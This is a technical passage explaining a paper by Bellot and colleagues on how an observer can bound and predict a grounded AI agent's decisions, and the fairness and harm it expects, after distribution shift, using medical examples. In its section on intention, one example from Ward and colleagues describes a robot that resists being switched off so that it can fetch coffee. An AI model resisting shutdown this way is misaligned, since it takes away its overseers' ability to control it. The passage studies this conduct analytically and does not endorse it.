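Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable*, for a given shift and context, if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. The two are equivalent when there are only two decisions. When there are many, weak predictability may be of little use, since the one decision the observer can rule out may be one that nobody was worried about. It is very useful if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions, because the observer then has a safety guarantee without knowing what the agent will do.

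### Limits on what nobody observed

The method for finding the worst case comes from statistics. Bellot and colleagues credit it to James Robins (1989) and Charles Manski (1990), who showed that records can put limits on the size of a causal effect even when they can't determine it exactly.

At the clinic whose physicians gave treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, 30% of patients got treatment 1 and recovered, 50% got treatment 1 and stayed ill, and 20% got treatment 0 and stayed ill. If the clinic gave everyone treatment 1, the first two groups would fare as before, but the clinic's records don't show how the remaining 20% would fare. Anywhere from none to all of them could recover, so the recovery rate on treatment 1 must be between 30% and 50%. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate on treatment 0 must be between 0% and 80%. The true rates, 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment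 0, are within these ranges.

The ranges overlap, so they don't show which treatment is better. Records like the clinic's always give overlapping ranges, because they can't rule out that the choice of treatment made no difference to anybody.

If an observer has good records of an agent and positivity holds, the records determine P_d(V) for every decision d. The observer then knows how the whole population fares on each treatment under training conditions, and lacks only how patients would fare at a blood pressure they did not have.

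### Deriving the bounds

Suppose the shift is an atomic intervention do(z) and, for now, that the agent observes no context. For any grounded model and any decision d, we can sort the cases by the value Z would have had without the intervention.

In some cases, Z would have been z without the intervention, so the intervention changes nothing and the utility is the same as in training. These cases make up a share P_d(z) of the total, and their average utility is E_d[Y | z], where the subscript means that the average is taken under P_d(V). Strictly, the relevant share and average are those in the agent's model, but a grounded agent's model matches the records on both.

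In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − P_d(z), the intervention gives Z a value it would not otherwise have had. The records contain no outcomes for these cases under the intervention, so the agent may expect any average utility from 0 to 1 in them.

Adding the two groups together gives a lower and an upper bound on the utility that the agent expects from d:

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] ≤ E_M̂[Y | do(z, d)] ≤ P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] + 1 − P_d(z)

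The worst case for d in a comparison with d* is a model that puts d at its lower bound and d* at its upper bound. So

min Δ(d, d*) = P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] − (1 − P_d*(z))

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out d* if and only if this number is above zero for some other decision d (Theorem 1).

In the medical example, 40% of patients have Z = 1 in training. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0. The second drug changes nothing for these patients but could have any effect on the other 60%. The agent may therefore expect a recovery rate between 0.4 and 1.0 on treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 on treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, its recovery rate minus treatment 0's is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its rate minus treatment 1's is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither difference is above zero, so the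 observer can't rule out either treatment. The training records still narrow the bounds a little, since without them both worst-case differences would be −1.

Now suppose that 90% of patients have Z = 1 in training, and that 90% of these recover if given treatment 1 and 10% if given treatment 0. The lower bound for treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The upper bound for treatment 0 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. The worst-case gap is 0.62, so every grounded agent will prescribe treatment 1 to patients who take the second drug.

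When utility is either 0 or 1, one can write the worst-case gap more simply as

P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_d*(Z=z, Y=0) − 1

The first term is the share of patients who have the right blood pressure and recover on d, and the second is the share who have it and stay ill on d*. Their sum must exceed 100%. In the example that succeeds, both are 81%. In the original medical example, they are 40% and 20% when d is treatment 1, and 20% and 0% when d is treatment 0.

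These formulas depend only on how the training environment responds to each decision, so the bounds are the same for every agent grounded in that environment. The agent's past choices add no information about M̂, because grounding already implies that they were the best ones in training.

### Bounds within a context

If the agent observes a context, the shift may affect that too. Suppose the context is whether a patient has a fever, which the second drug might cause or cure. Patients with Z = 1 in training will have a fever after the shift only if they had one before. The observer knows the average result for those with a fever, and those without one don't affect the agent's choice for patients with fevers. But any patient with another blood pressure could develop a fever after taking the drug and then respond to treatment in any way.

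The worst case for a decision is that all of these unknown patients turn up with a fever and get a utility of 0, and the best case is that they all turn up and get 1. So the bounds on E_M̂[Y | do(z, d), c] are

- lower: k E_d[Y | c, z] / (k + r)
- upper: (k E_d[Y | c, z] + r) / (k + r)

Here k is P_d(c, z), the share of patients in training with both the right context and the right blood pressure, and r is 1 − P_d(z), the share whose responses are unknown. This is the general form of Theorem 1. The worst-case gap is again the lower bound for d minus the upper bound for d*.

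How well this works depends on how common the context is. If 40% of all patients have both Z = 1 and a fever, and the other figures are the same as in the successful example, the lower bound for treatment 1 is 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72 and the upper bound for treatment 0 is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0. If only 5% of all patients have both, the bounds are 0.045 / 0.15 = 0.30 and 0.105 / 0.15 = 0.70. The treatments differ as much as before, but the worst-case gap is now −0.4 because the 10% of patients with unknown responses could outnumber the known fever patients two to one.

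An observer who knows that the shift can't change the context can get tighter bounds. Suppose the context is that the patient is over 80, which no drug can change. If 6% of patients are over 80, and 5% of all patients are both over 80 and have Z = 1, then the observer knows how five in six of the over-80s will respond. The lower bound for treatment 1 is 0.75 and the upper bound for treatment 0 is 0.25, so treatment 0 is ruled out again. Theorem 1 doesn't use this kind of knowledge.

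### Why the records cannot give better bounds

Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds for an atomic intervention are tight, meaning that some model that fits the records reaches them. Such a model keeps the environment's own mechanisms and adds a rule for cases where someone sets Z to z and it would otherwise have had another value. In those cases, the agent observes context c, and the utility is 0 after decision d and 1 after decision d*. Nobody sets Z in training, so the rule never applies there and the model reproduces the records exactly. After the shift, d is as bad and d* as good in this model as the bounds allow.

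An SCM can contain such a rule because Y and Z may share a latent input, such as the patient's type in the medical example. Model B is a worst case for treatment 1, with a gap of −0.4 once patients take the second drug. Model A comes close to the worst case for treatment 0, with a gap of −0.6. If type 2 patients with Z = 1 recovered on treatment 1 as well, the gap would be −0.8. This would not change the training records, because type 2 patients never have Z = 1 in training.

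An observer who can't rule out a decision with Theorem 1 needs another assumption or a different kind of evidence to make a better prediction. More records of the same kind, or a better analysis of them, would not help.

When there are more than two decisions, the observer can rule out d* only if one particular decision beats it in every model. This is because the same construction can produce a single model with d* at its upper bound and all the other decisions at their lower bounds. Any decision that beats d* in that model also beats it in every other model.

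### Ruling out all decisions but one

Strong predictability requires one decision whose lower bound is higher than the upper bound of every other decision. The agent will then choose that decision whichever model it has.

Bellot and colleagues instead say that the condition for strong predictability comes from Theorem 1 by requiring the inequality "for all" decisions d other than d*, not just "for some". But the inequality rules out d*, so their condition identifies a decision that is worse than all the others. This leaves a single candidate only if there are exactly two decisions.

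A third treatment shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of patients have Z = 1, and that treatment 1 works for 90% of these patients, treatment 2 for 80% and treatment 0 for 10%.

| Treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Treatments 1 and 2 both beat treatment 0 in every model, so the reworded condition holds. But their ranges overlap, and a grounded agent might choose either. If treatment 2 worked for only 70% of these patients, its upper bound would be 0.73, and the observer could predict that the agent would choose treatment 1.

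The overlap in the table is only 0.01, and measuring the bounds that precisely would take many thousands of records. Bellot and colleagues state their results for unlimited data and advise caution with small samples.

### The one-half threshold

Theorem 1 implies a simple condition for when records are good enough. Suppose there is no context and the decision doesn't affect Z, so that P_d(z) is the same number p for every decision. Let g be the difference between the average utilities of d and d* among the training cases with Z = z. The worst-case gap is then

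p × g − (1 − p)

which is above zero only if g is greater than (1 − p) / p.

| Share of training cases with Z = z | Difference in average utility needed to rule out a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 60% | More than 0.67 |
| 75% | More than 0.33 |
| 90% | More than 0.11 |
| 99% | More than 0.01 |

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so g can't be more than 1. An observer can therefore rule out a choice only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases. In the medical example, only 40% of patients had Z = 1, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment, whatever the treatments did for those patients. If the decision affects Z, the average of P_d(z) and P_d*(z) must instead be more than one half.

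The agent's context makes the condition stricter. The required difference becomes (1 − p) / P(c, z), so training cases with both the right context and the right value of Z must outnumber all cases with the wrong value of Z.

The gauge in the field reads wet on half of all days and dry on the other half, so records of ordinary days can't rule out either decision when it jams. If it jams on "wet", the rain-first agent irrigates and the gauge-first agent does not. If it jams on "dry", both irrigate, but a third grounded agent does not. This agent believes that jamming the gauge on "dry" makes rain certain on days when the gauge would have read wet. On days when the gauge would have read dry anyway, it expects the usual 10% chance of rain. It therefore puts the overall chance of rain at 55%, just above the threshold of about 54%, and doesn't irrigate. Its belief is bizarre, but it has never seen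 a jammed gauge, and nothing in the records contradicts the belief.

The threshold excludes many of the shifts for which people most want predictions. If the shift gives Z a value that never occurred in training, p is 0 and the bounds run from 0 to 1. The same is true if Z is continuous, since any exact value has probability 0. Shifts that fix several variables also tend to have a low p. If three independent variables each have the right value in 75% of training cases, all three do in only 42%. Theorem 1 is most useful when a condition that was already common in training holds in every case after the shift.

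### Predicting that nothing will change

Theorem 1 also never rules out the decision that was best in the same context during training, because in at least one of the models that fit the records, the shift makes no difference to what the agent should do. If the agent doesn't observe Z, this can be a model in which Z has no effect on anything. If it does, this can be a model like the gauge-first agent's, in which a reading means the same thing whatever produced it.

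An observer with records from only one environment can therefore prove that an agent will stick to its training decision after an atomic intervention, but needs other evidence to prove that it will switch. Where the theorem applies, extrapolating from the agent's past choices gives the same prediction. The theorem adds a guarantee that this prediction is correct, and it identifies the cases where there is no such guarantee.

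### Evidence from several environments

Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in more than one environment. Each additional environment is an experiment that fixes some of the variables in Z at the values they will have after the shift. The observer applies the method of Theorem 1 to each environment, counting as known the cases in which the remaining variables in Z also have the values they will have after the shift. Each environment yields a lower and an upper bound for each decision. The observer then takes the highest lower bound for d and the lowest upper bound for d*, which may come from different environments.

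Suppose the second drug will fix both blood pressure and heart rate. One experiment has fixed only blood pressure, and another only heart rate. Neither variable affects the other. In this table, a patient counts as covered if both variables have the right values in that environment.

| Environment | Patients covered | Recovery on treatment 1 | Recovery on treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
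| Blood pressure fixed | 70% | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Heart rate fixed | 70% | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.55 |

The second and third rows together rule out treatment 0, although no single row rules out either treatment. Treatment 1 cures at least 60% of patients according to the second row, and treatment 0 cures at most 55% according to the third. Treatment 1's cure rate is therefore at least 5 percentage points higher, so an agent grounded in both experiments will prescribe it.

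Bellot and colleagues prove that an experiment never makes the bounds wider than those from the unaltered environment. A patient who had the right blood pressure and heart rate in ordinary training also has them in either experiment, so the experiments can only add to the set of patients whose responses are known.

Theorem 2 is stated as an "if and only if" condition for any number of environments, but the proof that its bounds are tight covers only two experiments that between them fix all the variables in Z. With a third environment, an observer can sometimes do better. In the example, the first experiment covers the 70% of patients who naturally have the right heart rate, the second covers the 70% who naturally have the right blood pressure, and the ordinary records cover the 40% who have both. Since 70 + 70 − 40 = 100, every patient is in at least one of these groups. The observer can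 therefore add the recoveries in the two experiments and subtract those counted twice, which gives exactly 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.75 for treatment 1 and 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.45 for treatment 0. The true gap is 0.30. With other numbers, this calculation can rule out a treatment even when the condition in Theorem 2 fails. The theorem's bounds are always valid, but with three or more environments they don't show that prediction is impossible.

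If an experiment fixes all of Z at z, the share of unknown cases is zero, so the lower and upper bounds coincide and the observer can calculate the agent's choice. Suppose model B describes the real environment, and the hospital runs a trial in which everybody takes the second drug. The trial finds that 40% of patients recover on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. An agent grounded in the trial will switch to treatment 0. Richens and Everitt needed many altered environments to recover a complete causal model, but one is enough here because the observer wants to predict only one choice.

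The agent itself has to be grounded in the trial. If only the observer has read the results, the agent may still have model A, and it will then prescribe treatment 1 to patients for whom the observer knows that treatment 0 is better. Once the agent has learned from the trial, the uncertainty disappears, because its training now includes the conditions of deployment.

### When the agent does not know how the environment will change

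In all these cases, the agent knew exactly what the shift would do. Theorem 3 of Bellot and colleagues covers an agent that learns only which mechanisms will change, not how. An observer can't rule out any decision by such an agent in any context. The gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the records contain.

Suppose the medical agent hears that something will change the way blood pressure works. This could mean that the two levels will swap, so that every patient has the level they did not have in training. The records don't show how any patient would respond at that other level, so the agent may believe that, after the swap, treatment 0 will cure everyone and treatment 1 will cure no one, or the reverse. Both beliefs fit the records, and they give gaps of −1 and 1 between treatment 1 and treatment 0.

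Theorem 1 can rule out decisions because an atomic intervention leaves some cases unchanged. An unspecified shift might change every case, so it makes no difference if 99% of patients had Z = 1 in training, or if treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured none. Bellot and colleagues prove the theorem for variables with two values. In their model, each case responds to Z in a fixed way (always 0, always 1, the same as Z or the opposite of Z), and the shift changes which cases get which value of Z.

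This result shows what is possible, but most people would think it very unlikely that a change in a hospital's patients would swap everyone's blood pressure. The bounds don't reflect how unlikely this is, because they cover every model that fits the records, however contrived. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation. They contrast their approach with that of Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, who weight candidate theories of the environment by their probability given the data, and so get a probability of harm instead of a guarantee.

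### When the agent knows how common each context will be

An agent may know something about the result of a shift without knowing how the mechanism changed. For example, a hospital usually has statistics about the people it is going to treat. Theorem 4 covers shifts in variables that the agent observes as part of its context, when the agent knows how often each context will occur after the shift.

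In Bellot and colleagues' example, the hospital wants to use the medical agent for older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure (Z = 1), compared with 40% in training. The agent knows these percentages but not what has raised the patients' blood pressure. The observer wants to predict how it will treat a patient with Z = 1.

Out of every 100 patients, 60 are of types that never had Z = 1 in training, and all of them could be among the 90 who have it now. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of these 60 recovers on it. The other 30 patients with Z = 1 all recover, as they would have in training, so the recovery rate is 30 / 90, or 1/3. In the best case for treatment 0, all 60 recover on it, as do the 20 patients who had Z = 1 and recovered on treatment 0 in training, so the recovery rate is 80 / 90, or 8/9. The worst-case gap is 1/3 − 8/9 = −5/9, which the paper gives as −0.55.

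The calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 shows that Theorem 4 is less precise than Theorem 1. At worst, 80 of the 90 patients stay ill on treatment 0 and 10 recover. At best, all 60 patients whose outcomes are unknown recover on treatment 1 along with the 40 known to recover, which makes 100 recoveries among 90 patients. Theorem 4's formula uses this impossible figure and gives a gap of −1. Capping the recovery rate at 100% gives −8/9. Both treatments remain possible with either value. Bellot and colleagues note that the bound isn't tight in general, so an agent may be predictable even when Theorem 4 fails to show it.

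The general formula, for a context c that includes the shifted variables Z, is

Δ(d, d*) ≥ 1 − (2 + E_d*[Y | c] P_d*(c) − E_d[Y | c] P_d(c) + P_d(c) − 2P_d(z)) / P_σ(c)

where P_σ(c) is the probability of the context after the shift. In the preprint's main text, the last two terms in the brackets have the opposite signs. With those signs the first gap in the example would come out at −1.44, which is lower than any preference gap can be. The proof in the appendix leads to the formula given here, and this is the version that yields −0.55 and −1.

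If P_σ(c) rises to 1 in the example, so that every patient has Z = 1, the bounds become −0.4 and −0.8. These are the same as in Theorem 1 because the shift now has the same result as an atomic intervention.

Theorem 4 can rule out decisions when the training data are more one-sided. In the earlier example, 90% of patients had Z = 1, and the success rates were 90% and 10%. For a patient with Z = 1 in the new population, the worst-case gap is at least 1 − 0.38 / P_σ(Z=1), so the agent will keep prescribing treatment 1 to such patients as long as they make up more than 38% of the new population, whatever has changed their blood pressure. This result is much stronger than Theorem 3 allows and requires only one additional statistic. But the one-half threshold still applies, so the theorem can't rule out a decision if the context is Z alone and z occurred in half of the training cases or fewer.

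All of this assumes that the shift affects only the mechanisms of Z. That is a strong assumption for older patients, who differ from younger ones in much more than their blood pressure. If age also changes how people respond to the treatments, the function for Y has shifted too. The observer can then no longer assume that the patients who had Z = 1 in training would respond as they did before, and those were the only patients whose responses the observer knew.

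## What behaviour shows about the fairness and harm an agent expects

The bounds in the last section predict which treatment the medical agent will prescribe. A hospital might also want to know whether the agent thinks that some patients would have been better off on the other treatment, or that patients from one ethnic group do worse because of their group. Bellot and colleagues ask how far an observer can answer such questions from the records of a grounded agent. The records put some limits on what the agent can believe about harm, but they can never show that it expects a decision to be unfair, or that it expects one to be nearly fair.

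### Why the next decision does not settle it

Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. One agent believes that they cure the same half, so no patient's outcome depends on which one they get. Another believes that each treatment cures exactly the patients the other doesn't. Both agents expect either treatment to cure half of all patients, so both are indifferent between them, and a randomised trial would match both agents' predictions. But the second agent believes that if everyone were switched from one treatment to the other, the half who would have recovered would stay ill.

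The choice rule uses only the average utility of each decision. Harm depends on how the same patient would fare under two decisions, and fairness depends on how the same patient would fare as a member of another group. Two subjective models can lead to the same decisions but imply different answers to these counterfactual questions.

An agent's behaviour might reveal more about the harm it expects if the agent cared about harm for its own sake. If both agents did, and one of the two treatments was already standard, the second agent would have a reason to stick with it and the first would not. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a framework for such harm-averse decisions, but Bellot and colleagues' agents only maximise expected utility.

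### The counterfactual fairness gap

Bellot and colleagues adapt a proposal that Matt Kusner and his co-authors made in 2017. On their reading, a decision is fair to a person if it leads to the same utility in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belongs to a different group. Let Z be the protected attribute, with values z₀ and z₁, and let c be the rest of the context. The *counterfactual fairness gap* of decision d for people in group z₀ is

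Υ(d, c) = E_M̂[Y_{d,z₁} | z₀, c] − E_M̂[Y_d | z₀, c]

The first term is the average utility the agent thinks these people would have got, after the same decision, if they had belonged to group z₁. The second is the average utility it expects for them as they are. A positive difference means the agent thinks that being in their own group rather than z₁ lowers their average utility.

Grounding determines the second term, which must equal the average in the records, E_d[Y | z₀, c]. Call this average a. The records contain nothing about the first term, because it concerns people in group z₀ and none of them was ever in group z₁. It can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and subtracting a gives Theorem 5:

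−a ≤ Υ(d, c) ≤ 1 − a

The bounds are tight. A model reaches the lower bound if anyone who is moved from z₀ to z₁ would get a utility of 0, and the upper bound if they would get 1. Nobody is moved in training, so both models fit the records.

The interval always has width 1, and it contains 0 because a lies between 0 and 1. So no records can show that the agent expects a decision to be unfair in this sense. They also can't show that it expects the decision to be nearly fair, because one end of the interval is always at least 0.5 from 0.

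Suppose that Z in the medical example records which of two ethnic groups a patient belongs to, instead of blood pressure. Group 0 consists of types 2, 3 and 5. Only type 3 recovers on treatment 0, so a is 1/3 and the gap must be between −1/3 and 2/3. An agent with model A believes that none of the three types would have recovered on treatment 0 as members of group 1, which gives a gap of −1/3. An agent with model B believes that all three would have, which gives 2/3. The two models that fit the same records are at opposite ends of the interval. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem with the average for group z₁, which is 0.5 here. That is a slip, since model B's gap would then be out of bounds.)

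### Counterfactual harm

On the "counterfactual comparative" account, a decision harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it. To measure this, one has to say what would have happened instead, so Bellot and colleagues compare each decision d with a baseline decision d₀. For a utility that is either 0 or 1, the harm that the agent expects is

Ω(d, d₀, c) = E_M̂[max(0, Y_{d₀} − Y_d) | c]

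This is the expected utility lost relative to the baseline, counting only people who do worse under d, so one patient's recovery does not offset another's illness. If utility is either 0 or 1, it is the share of people for whom the baseline would succeed and d fails.

In the medical example, 60% of patients recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. With treatment 1 as the baseline, let s be the share of patients who would recover on both. The two recovery rates and s determine the remaining shares.

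| | Recover on treatment 1 | Stay ill on treatment 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover on treatment 0 | s | 0.4 − s | 0.4 |
| Stay ill on treatment 0 | 0.6 − s | s | 0.6 |

The harm from treatment 0 is 0.6 − s. No share can be negative, so s must be between 0 and 0.4, and the harm must be between 0.2 and 0.6. Models A and B both put it at 0.4, since in both of them types 1 and 2 recover only on treatment 1. The same reasoning gives the general bounds, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state and show to be the best possible:

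max(0, E_d₀[Y | c] − E_d[Y | c]) ≤ Ω(d, d₀, c) ≤ min(E_d₀[Y | c], 1 − E_d[Y | c])

In both the preprint and the published version, Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 6 instead bounds harm between max(0, E_d[Y | c] + E_d₀[Y | c] − 1) and min(E_d[Y | c], E_d₀[Y | c]). The proof correctly reduces harm to the probability that the baseline succeeds and the decision fails, but then gives the bounds on s, the share for whom both decisions succeed. If the baseline cured everyone and the decision cured nobody, the harm would be 1, but the printed formula would give 0.

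For the decision the agent prefers, the lower bound on harm is always zero, because a grounded agent's choice in training does at least as well on average as any baseline. The medical agent prescribes treatment 1, and the harm of this relative to treatment 0 is between 0 and 0.4. In both models it is 0.2, because type 3 patients would have recovered on treatment 0. An observer with these records alone can't prove that the agent expects its preferred decision to harm anybody. But the observer may be able to prove that the agent expects little harm, because a decision that succeeds for 95% of people can harm at most 5%.

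All of this applies only to the training environment. In the original example, where Z is blood pressure and a second drug sets it to 1, the two models no longer agree. The harm from treatment 0 compared with treatment 1 is 0.6 under model A and 0.2 under model B.

### Why harm is easier to bound than fairness

To calculate harm, an observer needs to know the average outcome under each of two decisions and how the two outcomes match up person by person. Grounding gives both averages but not the matching. This confines harm to an interval at most 0.5 wide, which shrinks to a point if either decision always succeeds or always fails. For the fairness gap, one of the two averages is missing. Theorem 1 could rule out decisions by relying on people who already had the value of Z that the shift would produce, but the fairness gap excludes those people.

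Measurements of other variables can narrow the range for harm, and Kuroki (2012) derives such bounds in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. In the medical example, we can calculate the bounds separately for each level of blood pressure, Z, which neither treatment affects. Everyone with Z = 1 recovers on treatment 1 and half of them recover on treatment 0, so treatment 0 harms exactly half of this group. Of the patients with Z = 0, a third recover on each treatment, so treatment 0 could harm anywhere from none to a third of them. This narrows the overall range for harm from 0.2–0.6 to 0.2–0.4.

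*What's the Harm?* (2022) warns that a change with no average effect can still make many people worse off. The patients with Z = 0 also illustrate this. Switching them from treatment 1 to treatment 0 doesn't change their recovery rate, but it makes type 2 patients ill and cures type 3 patients.

Causal assumptions can narrow the range further. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this with incomplete knowledge of the causal graph. Tian and Pearl consider "monotonicity", which here would mean that treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 cures. The harm from treatment 0 would then be exactly 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But the observer would need to know that the agent believes monotonicity holds. Agents with models A and B don't, because both models include type 3, whom treatment 0 cures and treatment 1 doesn't.

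Other people's choices can be informative too. Suppose each of two treatments cures half of the patients in a trial, but everybody recovers when patients choose for themselves. Every patient must then respond to at least one treatment, and since each treatment cures only half, nobody responds to both. An agent grounded in the trial and aware of the patients' choices must believe that switching everyone from one treatment to the other would harm exactly half of them. The medical agent's own choices can't provide this evidence, because they depend only on context already in the records.

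### Objections to counterfactual definitions

The most obvious objection to counterfactual harm is that it depends on the baseline. In the medical example, each treatment harms somebody when the other is the baseline. An agent that gives a useless pill harms the patient if the baseline is a cure, but not if the baseline is no treatment. Many people would say that even in the first case the agent only failed to help. A defender can reply that disagreements about harm are often disagreements about the baseline, and that under this definition people at least have to say which one they mean. The bounds work for any baseline that the agent has tried often enough.

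Backup causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent prescribes a drug that makes a patient ill, and a nurse would have given the same drug if the agent hadn't. The patient would have become ill anyway, so on the counterfactual account the agent did no harm.

Bellot and colleagues discuss an alternative, which they associate with Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, on which a decision harms a person if it causes the harm. They formalise this as the share of people with a good outcome after the baseline whom the decision would have made ill. For treatment 0 in the medical example, the share is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. This measure, which Tian and Pearl call the "probability of sufficiency", is still counterfactual, and it doesn't solve the problem of the nurse. If the nurse always steps in, there are no good outcomes under the baseline from which to calculate the share.

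Another objection is that nobody should base decisions on a quantity that no trial can measure. Richens and colleagues reply that any definition of harm that uses only what actually happened will miss harmful actions in some situations. They also argue that standard learning algorithms, which can't reason counterfactually, are bound to follow harmful policies after certain shifts.

Courts rely on counterfactual judgements. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often required that an exposure more than double the risk of an injury before holding anyone responsible. If there is no confounding, meeting this test means that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the exposure. But that can also be true when the risk less than doubles. The risk of staying ill is 60% on treatment 0 and 40% on treatment 1. Treatment 0 makes the risk only 1.5 times as high, so a claim by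 a patient who stayed ill on it would fail the courts' test. In both models, the chance that treatment 1 would have cured this patient is two thirds.

Counterfactual fairness has a problem of its own, which is that it may not be clear what changing someone's ethnic group would mean. Such a change might also alter their schooling, income and place of birth. It is easier to say what would happen if a form listed a different group, and an experimenter can actually make that change. If an agent is grounded in an experiment that sets Z to z₁ for everyone, its fairness gap is no longer uncertain. Leaving out the context, a step in Bellot and colleagues' proof gives the missing average as

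E_M̂[Y_{d,z₁} | z₀] = (E_M̂[Y | do(d, z₁)] − P(z₁) E_d[Y | z₁]) / P(z₀)

If 80% of patients recovered on treatment 0 in the experiment, as model B predicts, this would be (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1. If 20% recovered, as model A predicts, it would be 0.

Bellot and colleagues also consider the "direct discrimination gap", which compares the average utility of the whole population under two interventions that fix the context at c and differ only in the group. The records do constrain this gap, but the width of their bounds is 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of people in context c, so it is never less than 1. These bounds too always contain zero, so changing the definition doesn't help an observer prove unfairness.

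### From beliefs to intentions

Bellot and colleagues conclude that an observer can never establish that an agent "intends" to be unfair. They say an agent intends to be fair if its fairness gap is zero for every decision in every context. The gap depends on what the agent believes about groups, regardless of what it wants for them. An agent that thinks poverty makes one group's illnesses harder to cure has a nonzero gap, even if it puts the most effort into treating those patients.

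Unequal treatment, by contrast, can be visible in the agent's policy. If the agent sees a patient's group, an observer can compare its prescriptions for patients who differ only in group. This shows whether group affects the agent's decisions, but not how the agent expects group membership to affect recovery. Models A and B imply the same prescriptions in training but completely different effects of belonging to group 0.

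Intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, depends on the agent's reasons. By their test, the medical agent doesn't intend to harm type 3 patients, because it would have even less reason to switch to treatment 0 if that treatment were also certain to leave them ill. The test does count harm as intended when it is a means to the agent's goal. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee, and it intends to resist because it would skip that step if it were certain to stay on anyway. The broader legal notion of "indirect intent" also covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow from what it wanted. Under this notion, the harm the agent expected matters, and the observer can put only an upper limit on that expected harm for the agent's preferred decision.

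Testing for intention by guaranteeing outcomes one at a time can also mislead. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. If she were guaranteed one of them without donating, she might still donate for the other two, so an observer who tried each benefit separately could conclude that she intended none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good, and that contains no smaller set that would do the same. They count every outcome in such a set as intended. If guaranteeing one benefit doesn't stop Alice donating, guaranteeing any two will, because the third isn't enough on its own. Every benefit belongs to at least one of these pairs, so she intends all three. She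 also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because it belongs to no such set.

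## Weakening the assumptions about beliefs, rationality and goals

The results on choice, fairness and harm assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in training and that its utility is the one in the records. The predictions of its choices also assume that it always picks the best decision. Real agents won't fully meet these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time and recalculate the worst-case preference gap, which must be above zero for an observer to rule out a decision.

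Two versions of the medical example show what is lost with each change. In the original version, 40% of patients have Z = 1 in training, and the worst-case gap is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 for the reverse. In the other version, 90% have Z = 1, and treatment 1 cures 90% of them while treatment 0 cures 10%. The worst-case gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.62, which rules out treatment 0.

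### Beliefs that are roughly right

An agent is *approximately grounded* if, for every decision d, its beliefs P̂_d lie within some distance δ of the true distribution P_d. The observer now has to find the worst case over all beliefs within that distance, as well as over all the models that fit them. With no context and a utility of 0 or 1, the observer can rule out d* if

min [ P̂_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P̂_d*(Z=z, Y=0) − 1 ] > 0

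for some other decision d, where the minimum is over all beliefs within δ of the truth.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. They set δ to 0.1 and search for the minimum by sampling. They draw sets of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1) centred on the recorded ones, discard any set more than 0.1 away, calculate the gap for each of the others, and report the smallest. In the original example, this gives −0.55 and −0.88.

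The true minimum is lower in both cases. Each probability in the formula can be wrong by 0.1, so the first gap can fall by 0.2, from −0.4 to −0.6. The second can fall only from −0.8 to −0.9, because one of its two probabilities is already 0. Sampling finds only the worst case among the beliefs it draws, so a sampled gap just above zero would not guarantee that the true minimum is above zero. The exact minimum is easy to calculate for a table this small.

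In the 90% version, the same error lowers the gap from 0.62 to 0.42, and treatment 0 stays ruled out as long as δ is below 0.31. In rare contexts, a much smaller error can invalidate the prediction. If only 5% of patients have both a fever and Z = 1, an agent within a distance of 0.1 could be wrong about every one of them.

The right value of δ is hard to know, because good performance doesn't show that it is small. For example, the agent in the field that put its gauge's accuracy at 60% instead of 90% is at a distance of 0.3 from the truth. The agent's past choices added nothing to the records under exact grounding, but they become useful when its beliefs are only approximately right. Such an agent might think treatment 0 was better even in training, and an observer who sees it prescribe treatment 1 can rule that out. The formula above does not use this evidence.

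### Decisions that are nearly the best

An agent may also fail to notice that one decision is slightly better than another, or may not look for the best one. Bellot and colleagues represent this with a margin λ. The agent reliably avoids d* only if its own model rates some other decision better by more than λ, so the worst-case gap has to exceed λ instead of zero.

In the 90% version, the observer can still rule out treatment 0 if λ is less than 0.62. When two treatments perform more similarly, a smaller margin is enough to leave both possible. For example, in the earlier variant with a third treatment that worked for 70% of patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 beat the third treatment by at least 0.08, so a margin of 0.1 would leave both possible. If there is no context and the decision doesn't affect Z, the share of training cases with Z = z must now be more than (1 + λ)/2 instead of one half,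 which is 55% for a margin of 0.1.

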